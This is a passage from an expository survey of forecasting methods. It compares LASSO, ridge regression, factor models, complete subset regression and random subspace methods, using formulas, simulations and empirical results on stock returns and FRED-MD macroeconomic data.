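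Instability of this kind seriously weakens the argument that selection shows which variables matter, which Wang and colleagues count among its advantages over using factors. When two series are close substitutes, the LASSO may pick one over the other by luck, so a series' absence from the list is not evidence that it is irrelevant.

The damage to forecasts is usually much smaller, because the predictors that are hardest to tell apart also give nearly the same forecast. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the coefficient is about 0.4 whichever predictor the LASSO keeps. Switching from one to the other typically changes the forecast by about 0.13, while the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 1.

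This reassurance fails if the predictors stop moving together. In the data that Lee, Shi and Gao used, the earnings–price ratio of US shares moved with the dividend yield until about 2000. The link then broke down, and the two moved in opposite directions during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster who had selected one of them in the 1990s because it fit slightly better would have received very different forecasts by selecting the other. Keeping both, with smaller coefficients, would have made the forecasts less dependent on that choice.

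## The case for keeping every predictor: ridge regression and factors

Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, keeps both of two overlapping predictors and gives each a smaller coefficient. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(y_{t+h}-\beta_1x_{1,t}-\dots-\beta_Kx_{K,t}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^K\beta_j^2.$$

Unlike the LASSO, this has an exact solution for any pattern of correlation. If $X$ is the table of past predictor values, $y$ the list of outcomes and $I$ the identity matrix, the solution is

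$$\hat\beta=\left(\tfrac1TX'X+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\tfrac1TX'y.$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is least squares. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the matrix in brackets invertible, so the formula works even when there are more predictors than observations.

If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample and have variance one, $\tfrac1TX'X$ is the identity matrix, and ridge regression divides every least-squares coefficient by $1+\lambda$. In the three-predictor example, $\lambda=1$ gives a shrinkage factor of one half, so 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.4, 0.15 and −0.05. The LASSO gave 0.6, 0.1 and 0. (For uncorrelated predictors, complete subset regression also shrinks every coefficient by a common factor, as the next section shows.)

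One half is far too much shrinkage for this example. Let $c$ be the shrinkage factor and $S$ the sum of the squared true coefficients. The excess forecast error is then

$$(1-c)^2S+c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2K}{T},$$

where the first term is squared bias and the second is estimation error. The best factor is $c=S/(S+\sigma^2K/T)$. If the true coefficients really were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, with $\sigma=1$ and $T=100$, that would be 0.96. Heavy shrinkage pays only when the predictors are weak or numerous.

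The next table compares two cases with 50 uncorrelated predictors, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$. In the first, five predictors have coefficients of 0.5 and the other 45 have coefficients of zero. In the second, all 50 have coefficients of 0.05, below the threshold of 0.07 above which a predictor is worth including in least squares. The LASSO and ridge regression each use their best penalty.

| Excess forecast error | Five strong predictors | Fifty weak predictors |
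|---|---|---|
| Always forecast the mean | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Least squares | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LASSO | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Ridge regression | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Ridge regression is hardly better than least squares when there are five strong predictors, because it shrinks their coefficients by the same factor as those of the noise predictors. It performs best when there are 50 weak predictors, even though each one, considered alone, would be better left out.

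### What ridge regression does to correlated predictors

When predictors are correlated, the shrinkage is no longer uniform, and the easiest way to see this is through their principal components. The first component is the combination of predictors with the largest variance among those whose squared weights sum to one. The second has the largest variance among such combinations that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.95, the first component is proportional to their sum and has a variance of 1.95, while the second is proportional to their difference and has a variance of 0.05.

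Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient on a component with variance $d$ by

$$\frac{d}{d+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.2$ the factor is 0.91 for the sum and 0.20 for the difference.

This can help because every component in least squares adds the same $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error, whatever its variance, while a component with variance $d$ and true coefficient $\gamma$ contributes $d\gamma^2$ to the predictable variation. If $\gamma^2$ is about the same for every component, the low-variance ones add as much error as the others but much less information. The best factor is then exactly the ridge factor, with $\lambda=\sigma^2/(T\gamma^2)$. This is also the Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, in which the forecaster's prior is that the coefficients are drawn from one normal distribution centred on zero.

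Factor regression is a blunter version of the same idea. The forecaster standardises the predictors, computes their principal components, and runs least squares on the first few. Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample Inference and Forecasting in Misspecified Factor Models*, write both methods as weights on the components. Ridge weights fall smoothly as the components' variance falls, while factor regression gives a weight of one to the components it keeps and zero to the others.

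Suppose two equally important predictors again have a correlation of 0.95, and their sample covariances with the target happen to be 0.52 and 0.48. With $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, chance alone produces a gap at least this large in about 7% of samples. The last column gives the forecast when the first predictor is 1 and the second is −1. The correct forecast in that case is zero.

| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Forecast when they diverge |
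|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| LASSO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| One factor | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

This is why ridge regression and factors suit series that move together. They rely on what the series have in common, which the data measure well, and give little or no weight to the differences. This is a drawback when the differences help to predict, as they sometimes do. Long and short interest rates move together, but the gap between them is one of the best-known predictors of recessions. FRED-MD includes several such spreads as separate series, which partly protects a forecaster who uses these methods.

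### When factors beat ridge regression

Whether ridge regression or principal components works better depends on how the variances of the components decline. Carrasco and Rossi prove that if the variances decline gradually, both methods approach the best forecast at the same rate in most cases. If a small, fixed number of factors drives all the predictors, principal components approach it much faster than ridge regression.

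Suppose 100 predictors all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The first principal component has a variance of 50.5, and the other 99 each have a variance of 0.5. Ridge regression with $\lambda=5$ keeps 91% of the coefficient on the first component and 9% of the coefficient on each of the others. Raising $\lambda$ suppresses more of the noise from those 99 but also shrinks the first coefficient further. If the target depends only on the first component, a factor regression on that component avoids this trade-off, because it drops the other 99 without shrinking the first coefficient.

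That proviso is serious because principal components are computed without using the target. The factors that explain most of the variation in the predictors may have little to do with inflation, for example, and the useful one may be the fifteenth. McCracken and Ng's eight factors leave about half of the variation in FRED-MD unexplained, some of which may be useful. Carrasco and Rossi therefore choose the number of components by estimated forecast error instead of by how well they summarise the predictors. In their simulations, this gives substantial gains over the usual factor models when many factors matter or when the dominant ones are irrelevant to the target. Partial least squares, which they also study, goes further and builds the components themselves from the predictors' covariances with the target.

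### Weak signals

The strongest theoretical case for ridge regression over the LASSO comes from Shen and Xiu (2024), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* They measure the target from its mean and ask which methods beat a forecast of zero, which ignores every predictor. They call a signal weak when the predictors together carry so little information that, as the sample grows, the ratio of the zero forecast's excess error to that of the best possible method approaches one. Ordinary error bounds can't separate the methods in this setting, so Shen and Xiu work out the much smaller differences between them.

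The main conditions are these:

- The number of predictors grows at least in proportion to the number of observations.
- The sum of squared coefficients shrinks towards zero, but not faster than roughly $T^{-1/3}$.
- The coefficients are independent draws from one distribution, which may put most of them at exactly zero, though the main theorem excludes extreme sparsity.
- The predictors are normally distributed, with neither near-duplicates nor strong common factors among them.

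Let $\lambda^*$ be the best ridge penalty. The gap between the squared errors of ridge regression and the zero forecast is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\lambda}\right)^2-2\,\frac{\lambda^*}{\lambda}.$$

This gap is negative, meaning ridge regression does better, for every penalty above half of $\lambda^*$. Ridge regression still gains a little when the penalty is ten times too large, but it loses heavily when the penalty is far too small, and with no penalty the gap goes to infinity.

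The LASSO, by contrast, doesn't beat the zero forecast at any penalty. A threshold low enough to keep a weak predictor also keeps worthless predictors that happened to fit well. Raising the penalty removes these, but the forecast stays worse than zero until no predictors are left. Ridge regression avoids this selection problem because it multiplies every coefficient by the same small factor, and so uses a little information from each predictor.

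In the calculation with 50 weak predictors, the LASSO still did slightly better than the mean when the coefficients were 0.05. When they were 0.02, the mean had an excess error of 0.0200 and ridge regression 0.0185, while the LASSO's best penalty was so high that it dropped every predictor in more than 99% of samples.

The gains are small even for ridge regression. For uncorrelated predictors, Shen and Xiu's out-of-sample R² is approximately $(T/K)$ times the square of the true R². With as many predictors as observations and a true R² of 5%, the out-of-sample R² is about 0.25%. Correlation among the predictors raises this figure because it concentrates the information in fewer components.

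In Shen and Xiu's simulations with 500 observations, 300 predictors and a true R² of 5%, ridge regression usually beat the zero forecast even when only a fifth of the coefficients were non-zero. The LASSO selected nothing in 36% of those samples. With a true R² of 50%, the LASSO did better than ridge regression. They then compared the methods on six economic data sets. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in percent, measured against the more demanding benchmark where they tried two.

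| Target | Ridge regression | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| US stock market return, annual | 0.80 | −12.19 |
| Returns on individual US shares, monthly | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| US industrial production growth, monthly | 3.49 | 3.69 |
| Economic growth across 90 countries | 6.58 | −14.58 |
| Crime rates | 0.48 | −1.01 |
| Court rulings on takings of property | 1.89 | −3.43 |

Ridge regression is ahead in five of the six, but some of the margins are unreliable. The annual stock return result is based on 57 forecasts, and the LASSO's figure for economic growth varies enormously with how the countries are split between estimation and testing. The two methods tie on industrial production, which uses FRED-MD and is the closest of the six to everyday macroeconomic forecasting. FRED-MD has strong common factors, which the theory assumes are absent.

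Shen and Xiu also conclude that ridge regression can beat the LASSO when most true coefficients are zero, as long as the others are weak. Its success is therefore not evidence that the true relationship is dense, though it is often read that way. The Bayesian evidence in a later section bears more directly on whether the relationship is dense.

### Bias and variance in a finite sample

Montiel Olea, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator*, derive a formula for the bias and variance of ridge regression that allows for errors that are correlated over time and change in volatility. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the predictors, the error in the ridge coefficients, $\hat\beta-\beta$, is approximately normal, with

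$$\text{mean }-\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta\quad\text{and variance }\tfrac1T(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Omega(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The mean is the bias. The matrix $\Omega$ measures the noise in the products of predictors and errors, including its correlation over time.

In the three-predictor example with $\lambda=1$ and $T=100$, every standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the true coefficients equal the estimates, the bias is 0.05 for the coefficient of −0.1 and −0.4 for the coefficient of 0.8. The mean squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005 for the small coefficient and rises from 0.01 to 0.16 for the large one.

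Standard large-sample theory does not capture this trade-off. If $\lambda$ goes to zero quickly enough, ridge regression becomes indistinguishable from least squares, and if $\lambda$ and the coefficients both stay fixed, the bias dominates. Montiel Olea and colleagues instead treat every predictor as weak by letting the true coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, which keeps bias and standard error comparable.

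Under the approximation, the best penalty $\lambda$ for uncorrelated predictors with equal variances is proportional to the total noise in $\Omega$ and inversely proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. If overlapping forecast periods triple that noise, the penalty should triple too. In this setting, no amount of data can determine the sum of squared coefficients precisely, so the forecaster has to supply either a prior average or an upper bound for it. The theory also holds the number of predictors fixed as the sample grows, so it suits 20 predictors and 800 months much better than 248 predictors and 252 quarters.

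### The dispute over very large models of stock returns

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, took the principle of keeping every predictor to an extreme. They turned 15 standard predictors of the US stock market into as many as 12,000. To make each pair of new predictors, they formed a weighted sum of the original 15, using random weights, and took its sine and cosine. Enough of these predictors together can approximate almost any smooth relationship. They then estimated regressions on as little as twelve months of data.

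When predictors outnumber observations, many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Letting the ridge penalty go to zero picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, a method known as ridgeless regression. Least squares forecasts very badly as the number of predictors approaches the number of observations, but beyond that point ridgeless regression can improve again, because with more predictors a perfect fit needs only small coefficients. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with suitable shrinkage, adding predictors beyond this point keeps improving forecasts in expectation, because the gain from approximating an unknown relationship outweighs the added estimation error.

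They judged the forecasts by using them to decide how much to invest in the market each month. Over 1926–2020, this raised the annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation) by up to about 0.47 compared with holding the market. Most of the models had clearly negative out-of-sample R², which is compatible with a higher Sharpe ratio. Forecasts ten times too large have huge squared errors but still have the right sign, and multiplying every position by ten leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. The negative R² also fits Shen and Xiu's finding that ridgeless regression does worse than the zero forecast when signals are weak.

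Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learned nothing from its twelve months of training data. With more predictors than observations, a ridgeless forecast is always a weighted sum of past outcomes, and the weights depend only on how similar today's predictors are to those of each past month. Most of the 15 predictors move slowly, so the most similar months are the latest ones, and the forecast puts the most weight on recent returns. When the predictors are volatile, no past month looks similar and all the weights shrink. The result is a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen and cuts its positions in turbulent times.

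Nagel built such a strategy by hand, with weights that decline linearly over twelve months, divided by the variance of the predictors. Adjusted for market exposure, its return-to-risk ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 predictors. It accounted for about two thirds of the large model's abnormal return, and the rest was statistically insignificant. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

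Two further tests by Nagel are harder to explain away. In the first, he added artificial noise to the returns so that rises tended to reverse. A model that learns from data should have stopped buying after rises, but this one kept buying and lost money. In the second, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor, which destroys most of the predictor's information about returns but preserves its persistence and volatility. The ratio of return to risk fell only slightly, to 0.23.

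Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Their evidence includes a placebo test in which artificial predictors with the same persistence fail to reproduce the profits. Nagel answers that these placebo predictors have constant volatility, so they could not produce a strategy that cuts its positions in turbulent times. Nagel is more convincing on this point, since his own placebo keeps the changing volatility and still reproduces the profits. His objection does not affect the theorems. He accepts that large models with proper shrinkage may well forecast better than artificially sparse ones, and disputes only that twelve months of stock returns can demonstrate it.

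*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) shows that a model can start from a very large set of factors and still be sparse, though it studies portfolios of individual shares, a different problem from forecasting the market. It constructs as many as 432 million candidate factors from 130 company characteristics and fits 180 months of data exactly in two ways. Of all the solutions that fit exactly, the dense one has the smallest sum of squared coefficients and the sparse one has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The sparse solution is the LASSO's solution as its penalty goes to zero, and it needs at most 180 factors.

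The dense portfolio did better at lower complexity, including at 1,000 candidate factors per observation, the limit of earlier work. With all 432 million candidates, the sparse portfolio did slightly better, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. That gap is small for 30 years of returns, and it gives little support for using a short list of economic variables. Each factor is a nonlinear mixture of all 130 characteristics, and the sparse portfolio depended on them more evenly than the dense one did. Its most influential characteristic accounted for 1.15% of its total sensitivity, compared with 2.17% for the dense portfolio.

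## The case for averaging small regressions: complete subset regression

Instead of putting all the predictors into one model, as ridge regression does, Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, proposed running many small regressions and averaging their forecasts. Complete subset regression (CSR) works as follows:

1. Choose a subset size $k$ between 1 and $K$.
2. List every set of exactly $k$ of the $K$ predictors.
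3. For each set, regress the target on those $k$ predictors by ordinary least squares.
4. Use today's predictor values to compute one forecast from each regression.
5. Average all the forecasts with equal weights.

The number of regressions is $K!/(k!(K-k)!)$. With 12 predictors, there are 12 regressions for $k=1$, 66 for $k=2$, 220 for $k=3$ and 924 for $k=6$. With the 122 usable series in FRED-MD, there are 7,381 regressions for $k=2$ and about 140 trillion for $k=10$, so forecasters with many predictors run a random sample of the regressions.

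When $k=K$, the only regression is least squares on all the predictors. The case $k=1$ was already familiar in finance, because David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou had averaged one-predictor forecasts of US stock returns in 2010.

The case for averaging rests on a piece of algebra. If $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the forecasts, $\bar f$ is their average and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$(y-\bar f)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(y-f_i)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

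The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If two regressions forecast 1 and 3 and the outcome is 2.5, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The combined forecast of 2 has a squared error of 0.25. When the forecasts differ, the combined forecast therefore has a smaller squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, though the best of them may be more accurate. A forecaster who can't identify the best one in advance loses little accuracy by averaging.

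### Uncorrelated predictors

Averaging the forecasts gives the same result as averaging the coefficients, with a zero wherever a regression leaves a predictor out. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, and let $b_j$ be the coefficient on predictor $j$ in the least-squares regression on all $K$. Its coefficient is then $b_j$ in every regression that includes it. A fraction $k/K$ of the regressions do so, because each one uses $k$ of the $K$ predictors and the method treats all predictors alike. Hence

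$$\hat\beta_j=\frac kK\,b_j.$$

In the three-predictor example with $k=1$, the three regressions forecast 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 above the mean when every predictor equals one. Their average is 0.33, and the implied coefficients are 0.27, 0.10 and −0.03. Ridge regression with $\lambda=2$ gives the same answer because it divides each coefficient by $1+\lambda$. For uncorrelated predictors, CSR is ridge regression with only $K$ possible penalties.

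At a fixed $k$, a longer list of candidates means more shrinkage, because the factor $k/K$ falls. With $k=2$, CSR keeps a fifth of each coefficient if there are 10 candidates and a tenth if there are 20, so a forecaster who adds 10 worthless series to a list of 10 without raising $k$ halves the weight on the useful ones. The 2012 working paper by Elliott and colleagues, *Complete Subset Regressions*, states that shrinkage decreases as $K$ rises, and the published article repeats the sentence. This is a slip, because the paper's formula and the sentence that follows both imply that shrinkage increases.

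### Correlated predictors

When predictors are correlated, each coefficient in a small regression picks up part of the effect of the omitted predictors. Econometricians usually try to avoid this omitted-variable bias, but in CSR it offsets some of the shrinkage.

Take two standardised predictors with true coefficients of 1 and 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, in a sample long enough to ignore sampling error. In a regression on the first predictor alone, the coefficient is $1+\rho$, its own effect plus the part of the second predictor's effect that it picks up. With $k=1$ each predictor appears in one of the two regressions, so each CSR coefficient is

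$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

CSR halves both coefficients when the predictors are uncorrelated, but shrinks them by only 2.5% when their correlation is 0.95. The next table also gives the coefficients for two other cases.

| Correlation $\rho$ | True coefficients 1 and 1 | True coefficients 1 and 0 | True coefficients 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 and −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.25 and −0.25 |
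| 0.95 | 0.975 and 0.975 | 0.50 and 0.475 | 0.025 and −0.025 |

The offset works only when correlated predictors affect the target in the same direction. If their effects oppose each other, as with a long and a short interest rate whose difference matters, CSR with $k=1$ removes nearly all of the information. CSR can also move a coefficient away from zero, as in the middle case, where a worthless predictor that closely tracks a useful one receives almost half of the useful one's effect. This does little harm as long as the two move together.

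The general result of Elliott and colleagues covers any $K$, $k$ and pattern of correlation. If $b$ is the list of least-squares coefficients and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the predictors, the CSR coefficients are approximately $\Lambda b$ in a long sample, where

$$\Lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(P_i\Sigma P_i)^{-}P_i\Sigma.$$

Here $n$ is the number of subsets, and $P_i$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the predictors in subset $i$ and zeros for the rest. The superscript minus means inverting the block that belongs to the included predictors and leaving zeros elsewhere. Each term in the sum converts the full regression's coefficients into those of one small regression, omitted-variable bias included. With three standardised predictors and $k=1$,

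$$\Lambda=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho_{12}&\rho_{13}\\\rho_{12}&1&\rho_{23}\\\rho_{13}&\rho_{23}&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so each CSR coefficient is a third of the predictor's own least-squares coefficient plus a third of the others, weighted by their correlations with it.

For $k=1$ and standardised predictors, $\Lambda$ is the correlation matrix divided by $K$. CSR therefore multiplies the coefficient on a principal component with variance $d$ by $d/K$, while ridge regression multiplies it by $d/(d+\lambda)$. Both factors are largest for the components with the largest variance.

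With larger subsets, CSR and ridge regression can shrink coefficients by nearly the same amounts. In the earlier example with 100 equally correlated predictors, ridge regression kept 91% of the coefficient on the first component and 9% on each of the others, while CSR with $k=10$ keeps 92% and 9%. A well-tuned ridge regression can therefore do much of what CSR does.

### The best subset size

For uncorrelated predictors, the excess forecast error follows from the formula for a uniform shrinkage factor, with $k/K$ as the factor. It is convenient to measure the error in units of $\sigma^2/T$, the cost of estimating one coefficient. Let $B$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients multiplied by $T/\sigma^2$, which measures how strong the signal is relative to sampling error. The excess error in these units, which Elliott and colleagues call the risk, is

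$$K\left(\frac kK\right)^2+\left(1-\frac kK\right)^2B.$$

The first term is estimation error and the second is squared bias. The sum is smallest when $k/K=B/(B+K)$.

Suppose there are 10 predictors and $B=2.5$, so a typical true coefficient is half its standard error. The last column of the table gives the expected risk of one small regression chosen at random.

| Subset size $k$ | Estimation error | Squared bias | Risk of CSR | Risk of one regression |
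|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (historical mean) | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 2.13 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.25 |
| 10 (least squares) | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The best subset size is 2, with a risk of 2.0 against 10 for least squares. The average of all 45 two-predictor regressions forecasts better than the historical mean, which ignores the predictors, even though a single two-predictor regression forecasts worse. Most of the improvement over least squares comes from avoiding its estimation error. With $T=200$, the gain over the historical mean is only 0.25% of the noise variance.

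The best $k$ depends on the total strength of the signal relative to the number of candidate predictors, so it does not show how many of them matter. In this example, all ten could have the same true coefficient and the best $k$ would still be 2.

### Simulations

Elliott and colleagues simulated 25,000 samples of 100 observations with eight predictors. In one design, all eight predictors had true coefficients of $\sigma/\sqrt T$, which is the standard error of a coefficient when predictors are uncorrelated. In the other, only the first four did, and the rest had coefficients of zero. They compared CSR with several other methods, including bagging, which resamples the data many times, keeps the predictors that pass a significance test in each resample, and averages the resulting forecasts. The table gives the out-of-sample R² against the historical mean, in percent. For each tuned method,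 it shows the result at the best setting they reported.

| Relevant predictors, correlation | CSR (best $k$) | Ridge regression | LASSO | Bagging | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, 0 | 3.50 (4) | 3.50 | 2.16 | 1.75 | −1.23 |
| Eight, 0.5 | 24.62 (3) | 24.31 | 22.49 | 20.85 | 19.58 |
| Eight, 0.95 | 37.56 (1) | 37.47 | 36.75 | 34.55 | 32.56 |
| Four, 0 | 1.00 (2) | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.42 | −5.59 |
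| Four, 0.5 | 7.13 (2) | 7.03 | 5.87 | 4.77 | 0.62 |
| Four, 0.95 | 12.53 (1) | 12.50 | 12.19 | 9.62 | 5.40 |

CSR and ridge regression are nearly tied throughout. Ridge regression is very slightly ahead with four relevant, uncorrelated predictors, although Elliott and colleagues write that the best subset regression beats the best ridge regression in all cases. The best subset size falls as the correlation between predictors rises, because each small regression captures more of the effect of the predictors it leaves out. The LASSO does worse even when half of the predictors are irrelevant, because it can't separate true coefficients of about one standard error from noise.

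These designs suit CSR because all the non-zero coefficients are positive and equal, and so are all the correlations, so omitted-variable bias helps. No design has correlated predictors with opposing effects, the case where small subsets fail in the table of two-predictor cases.

### Forecasting the US equity premium

The main empirical test was the equity premium, the quarterly return on the S&P 500 minus the Treasury bill rate. This is a natural target for a method built for weak predictors. Elliott and colleagues used 12 predictors, among them the dividend–price ratio, the Treasury bill rate, inflation and the ratio of investment to capital. Their data began in 1947, and they re-estimated every regression each quarter on an expanding window to forecast 1965 to 2010, a total of 184 forecasts. The out-of-sample R² against the historical mean was:

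| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², percent | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −3.7 | −9.0 | −16.9 |

Only five of the 12 predictors had a positive R² on their own, and the best, the investment–capital ratio, reached 2.3%. The average of two-predictor regressions had a much higher R².

Neither small models nor averaging alone explains the gain. Elliott and colleagues used AIC and BIC to select a single regression each quarter. The regressions selected by AIC had 4.9 predictors on average and those selected by BIC had 2.7, yet both methods did worse than CSR at every $k$ up to 10. An equal-weighted average of all 4,096 possible regressions did worse than CSR with any $k$ from 1 to 6. About 60% of those regressions have five, six or seven predictors, so their average behaves much like CSR with $k=6$.

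A forecaster in 1965 would not have known that 2 or 3 was the best subset size, so Elliott and colleagues ran a second test in which each method used, at each date, the setting with the best record so far. These forecasts start in 1970. The table also includes Bayesian model averaging, which weights all possible regressions by their estimated probability of being correct.

| Method | R², best fixed setting, 1965–2010 | R², setting chosen in real time, 1970–2010 |
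|---|---|---|
| CSR | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Bagging | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.9 | −1.6 |
| LASSO | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Elastic net | 0.2 | −4.7 |
| Single best predictor | 2.3 | −9.8 |

CSR is still ahead, but it leads ridge regression by less than one percentage point. CSR, ridge regression and bagging each improve on the historical mean, and the improvements are significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

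The choice of $k$ probably explains little of the fall from 4.1% to 1.5%, because the real-time procedure chose only 2 or 3, and both did about equally well over the full period. The other difference between the two tests is that the second omits 1965 to 1969, which suggests that the 4.1% figure depended heavily on those five years.

Small gains in accuracy can still matter to investors. An investor with moderate risk aversion who could hold between 0 and 150% of wealth in shares would have gained the equivalent of an extra 1.3% a year by using the real-time CSR forecasts instead of the historical mean. The gain was 1.1% for ridge regression and slightly negative for the LASSO. *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction* (Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues, 2013) extended CSR to quantile regressions and combined the quantile forecasts into a forecast of the premium.

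### Whether the comparison was fair

The rivals could only be as good as the settings that Elliott and colleagues tried. For the LASSO, they capped the sum of absolute coefficients and reported results for just six values of the cap, with nothing between 5 and 20:

| Cap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², percent | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.66 | −2.83 | −9.72 |

The grid is coarse, but that probably does not explain the result. The R² peaks near a cap of 3 and is already falling where the gap begins, so the missing values are unlikely to include a good forecast. A finer grid around 3 might have raised the R² slightly, but hardly by four percentage points. It might have mattered more in the real-time test, where a jump between distant settings can change the forecast a lot. The LASSO's failure is also consistent with Shen and Xiu's theory of weak signals and their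 results for annual stock returns.

The case that the comparison was unfair is stronger for ridge regression. Its R² rose from 1.2% at a penalty of 100 to 2.3% at 150 and 2.8% at 200, the largest penalty tried. Elliott and colleagues added this penalty to the sum of squared errors, so it equals $T\lambda$ in the notation used here, and 200 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 2.8 with the first 72 quarters of data and 0.8 by the end. For standardised, uncorrelated predictors, matching CSR with $k=2$ and $K=12$ would take a $\lambda$ of 5. The actual predictors are correlated, so the match is only rough, but the penalties tried were clearly too small for ridge regression to shrink as heavily as CSR. The study is therefore good evidence that heavy shrinkage improves stock return forecasts, but only weak evidence that CSR is the best way to apply it.

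### Random subsets

When the list of predictors is long, CSR has too many subsets to run them all, so the obvious shortcut is to draw subsets at random. Elliott and colleagues tested this with 15 simulated predictors, where they could still run every regression. Using roughly a quarter of the subsets changed the R² by less than 0.15 percentage points at every $k$ from 3 upwards. In the stock return data, averaging fewer than 100 randomly chosen regressions came close to averaging all 4,096.

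Search algorithms that favour regressions with a better fit did no better than random draws. Weighting the stock return regressions by fit rather than equally raised the R² at $k=2$ from 4.10% to 4.14%. Equal weights work almost as well when no small regression is clearly better than the others.

Boot and Nibbering (2016), in *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, proved that the number of random draws needed to get close to the average over all subsets grows only roughly in proportion to the number of candidate predictors, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 candidates, their rule gives about 460 draws, and they used 1,000. There are about $3\times10^{25}$ subsets of size 30. With 1,000 draws of that size, each predictor appears in about 300 regressions, give or take 15, so chance barely affects its weight.

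They also derived an upper bound on the forecast error for correlated predictors. In the units of the risk formula, and leaving aside any predictors that the forecaster includes in every regression, the bound is

$$k+\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\left[\beta'\Sigma\beta-\frac kK\,\beta'\Sigma\left(\frac{k-1}{K-1}\Sigma+\frac{K-k}{K-1}D\right)^{-1}\Sigma\beta\right],$$

where $D$ contains the predictors' variances and ignores their correlations. The first term is the estimation error of a single regression with $k$ predictors. The bracket is the signal that small regressions miss. At $k=1$ the inner matrix is $D$ alone, because one-predictor regressions take no account of how predictors overlap. At $k=K$ it is $\Sigma$, the bracket is zero, and the bound equals the risk of least squares.

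The proof uses the fact that an average forecast is at least as good as a typical member, so the bound misses much of the benefit of averaging. For uncorrelated predictors the bound reduces to $k+(1-k/K)B$, the last column of the risk table. With $K=10$, $B=2.5$ and $k=2$ it is 4, twice the true risk. Minimizing the bound in that example gives $k=0$, so it is a poor guide to the subset size.

In the uncorrelated case, random subsets of any size below $K$ have a lower risk than least squares whenever $B$ is less than $K$. This condition means that the predictors are weak on average, with a mean squared coefficient smaller than the sampling variance of a coefficient estimate. The theory assumes a fixed number of predictors, a long sample, and true coefficients that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

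Boot and Nibbering studied random subsets alongside random projection, which builds each small regression from $k$ random linear combinations of all the predictors. Like ridge regression, random projection shrinks low-variance components most, so it does better than random subsets when the useful information lies in the high-variance components and worse when it lies elsewhere. In one simulation where the target depended on ten components of intermediate variance, random subsets were the only method of six that beat the historical mean.

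### Macroeconomic forecasts

Boot and Nibbering tested both methods on FRED-MD by forecasting each of 130 series one month ahead from 1980 to 2014. They included four lags of the target in every regression, drew the small regressions' other predictors from 131 candidates, and chose $k$ and the other methods' settings based on past forecast performance. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in percent, relative to a regression on the four lags alone.

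| Target | Random subsets | Random projection | Ridge regression | LASSO | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 18.0 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 17.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| Inflation | 11.2 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Treasury bill rate | 9.4 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Average of all 130 series | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

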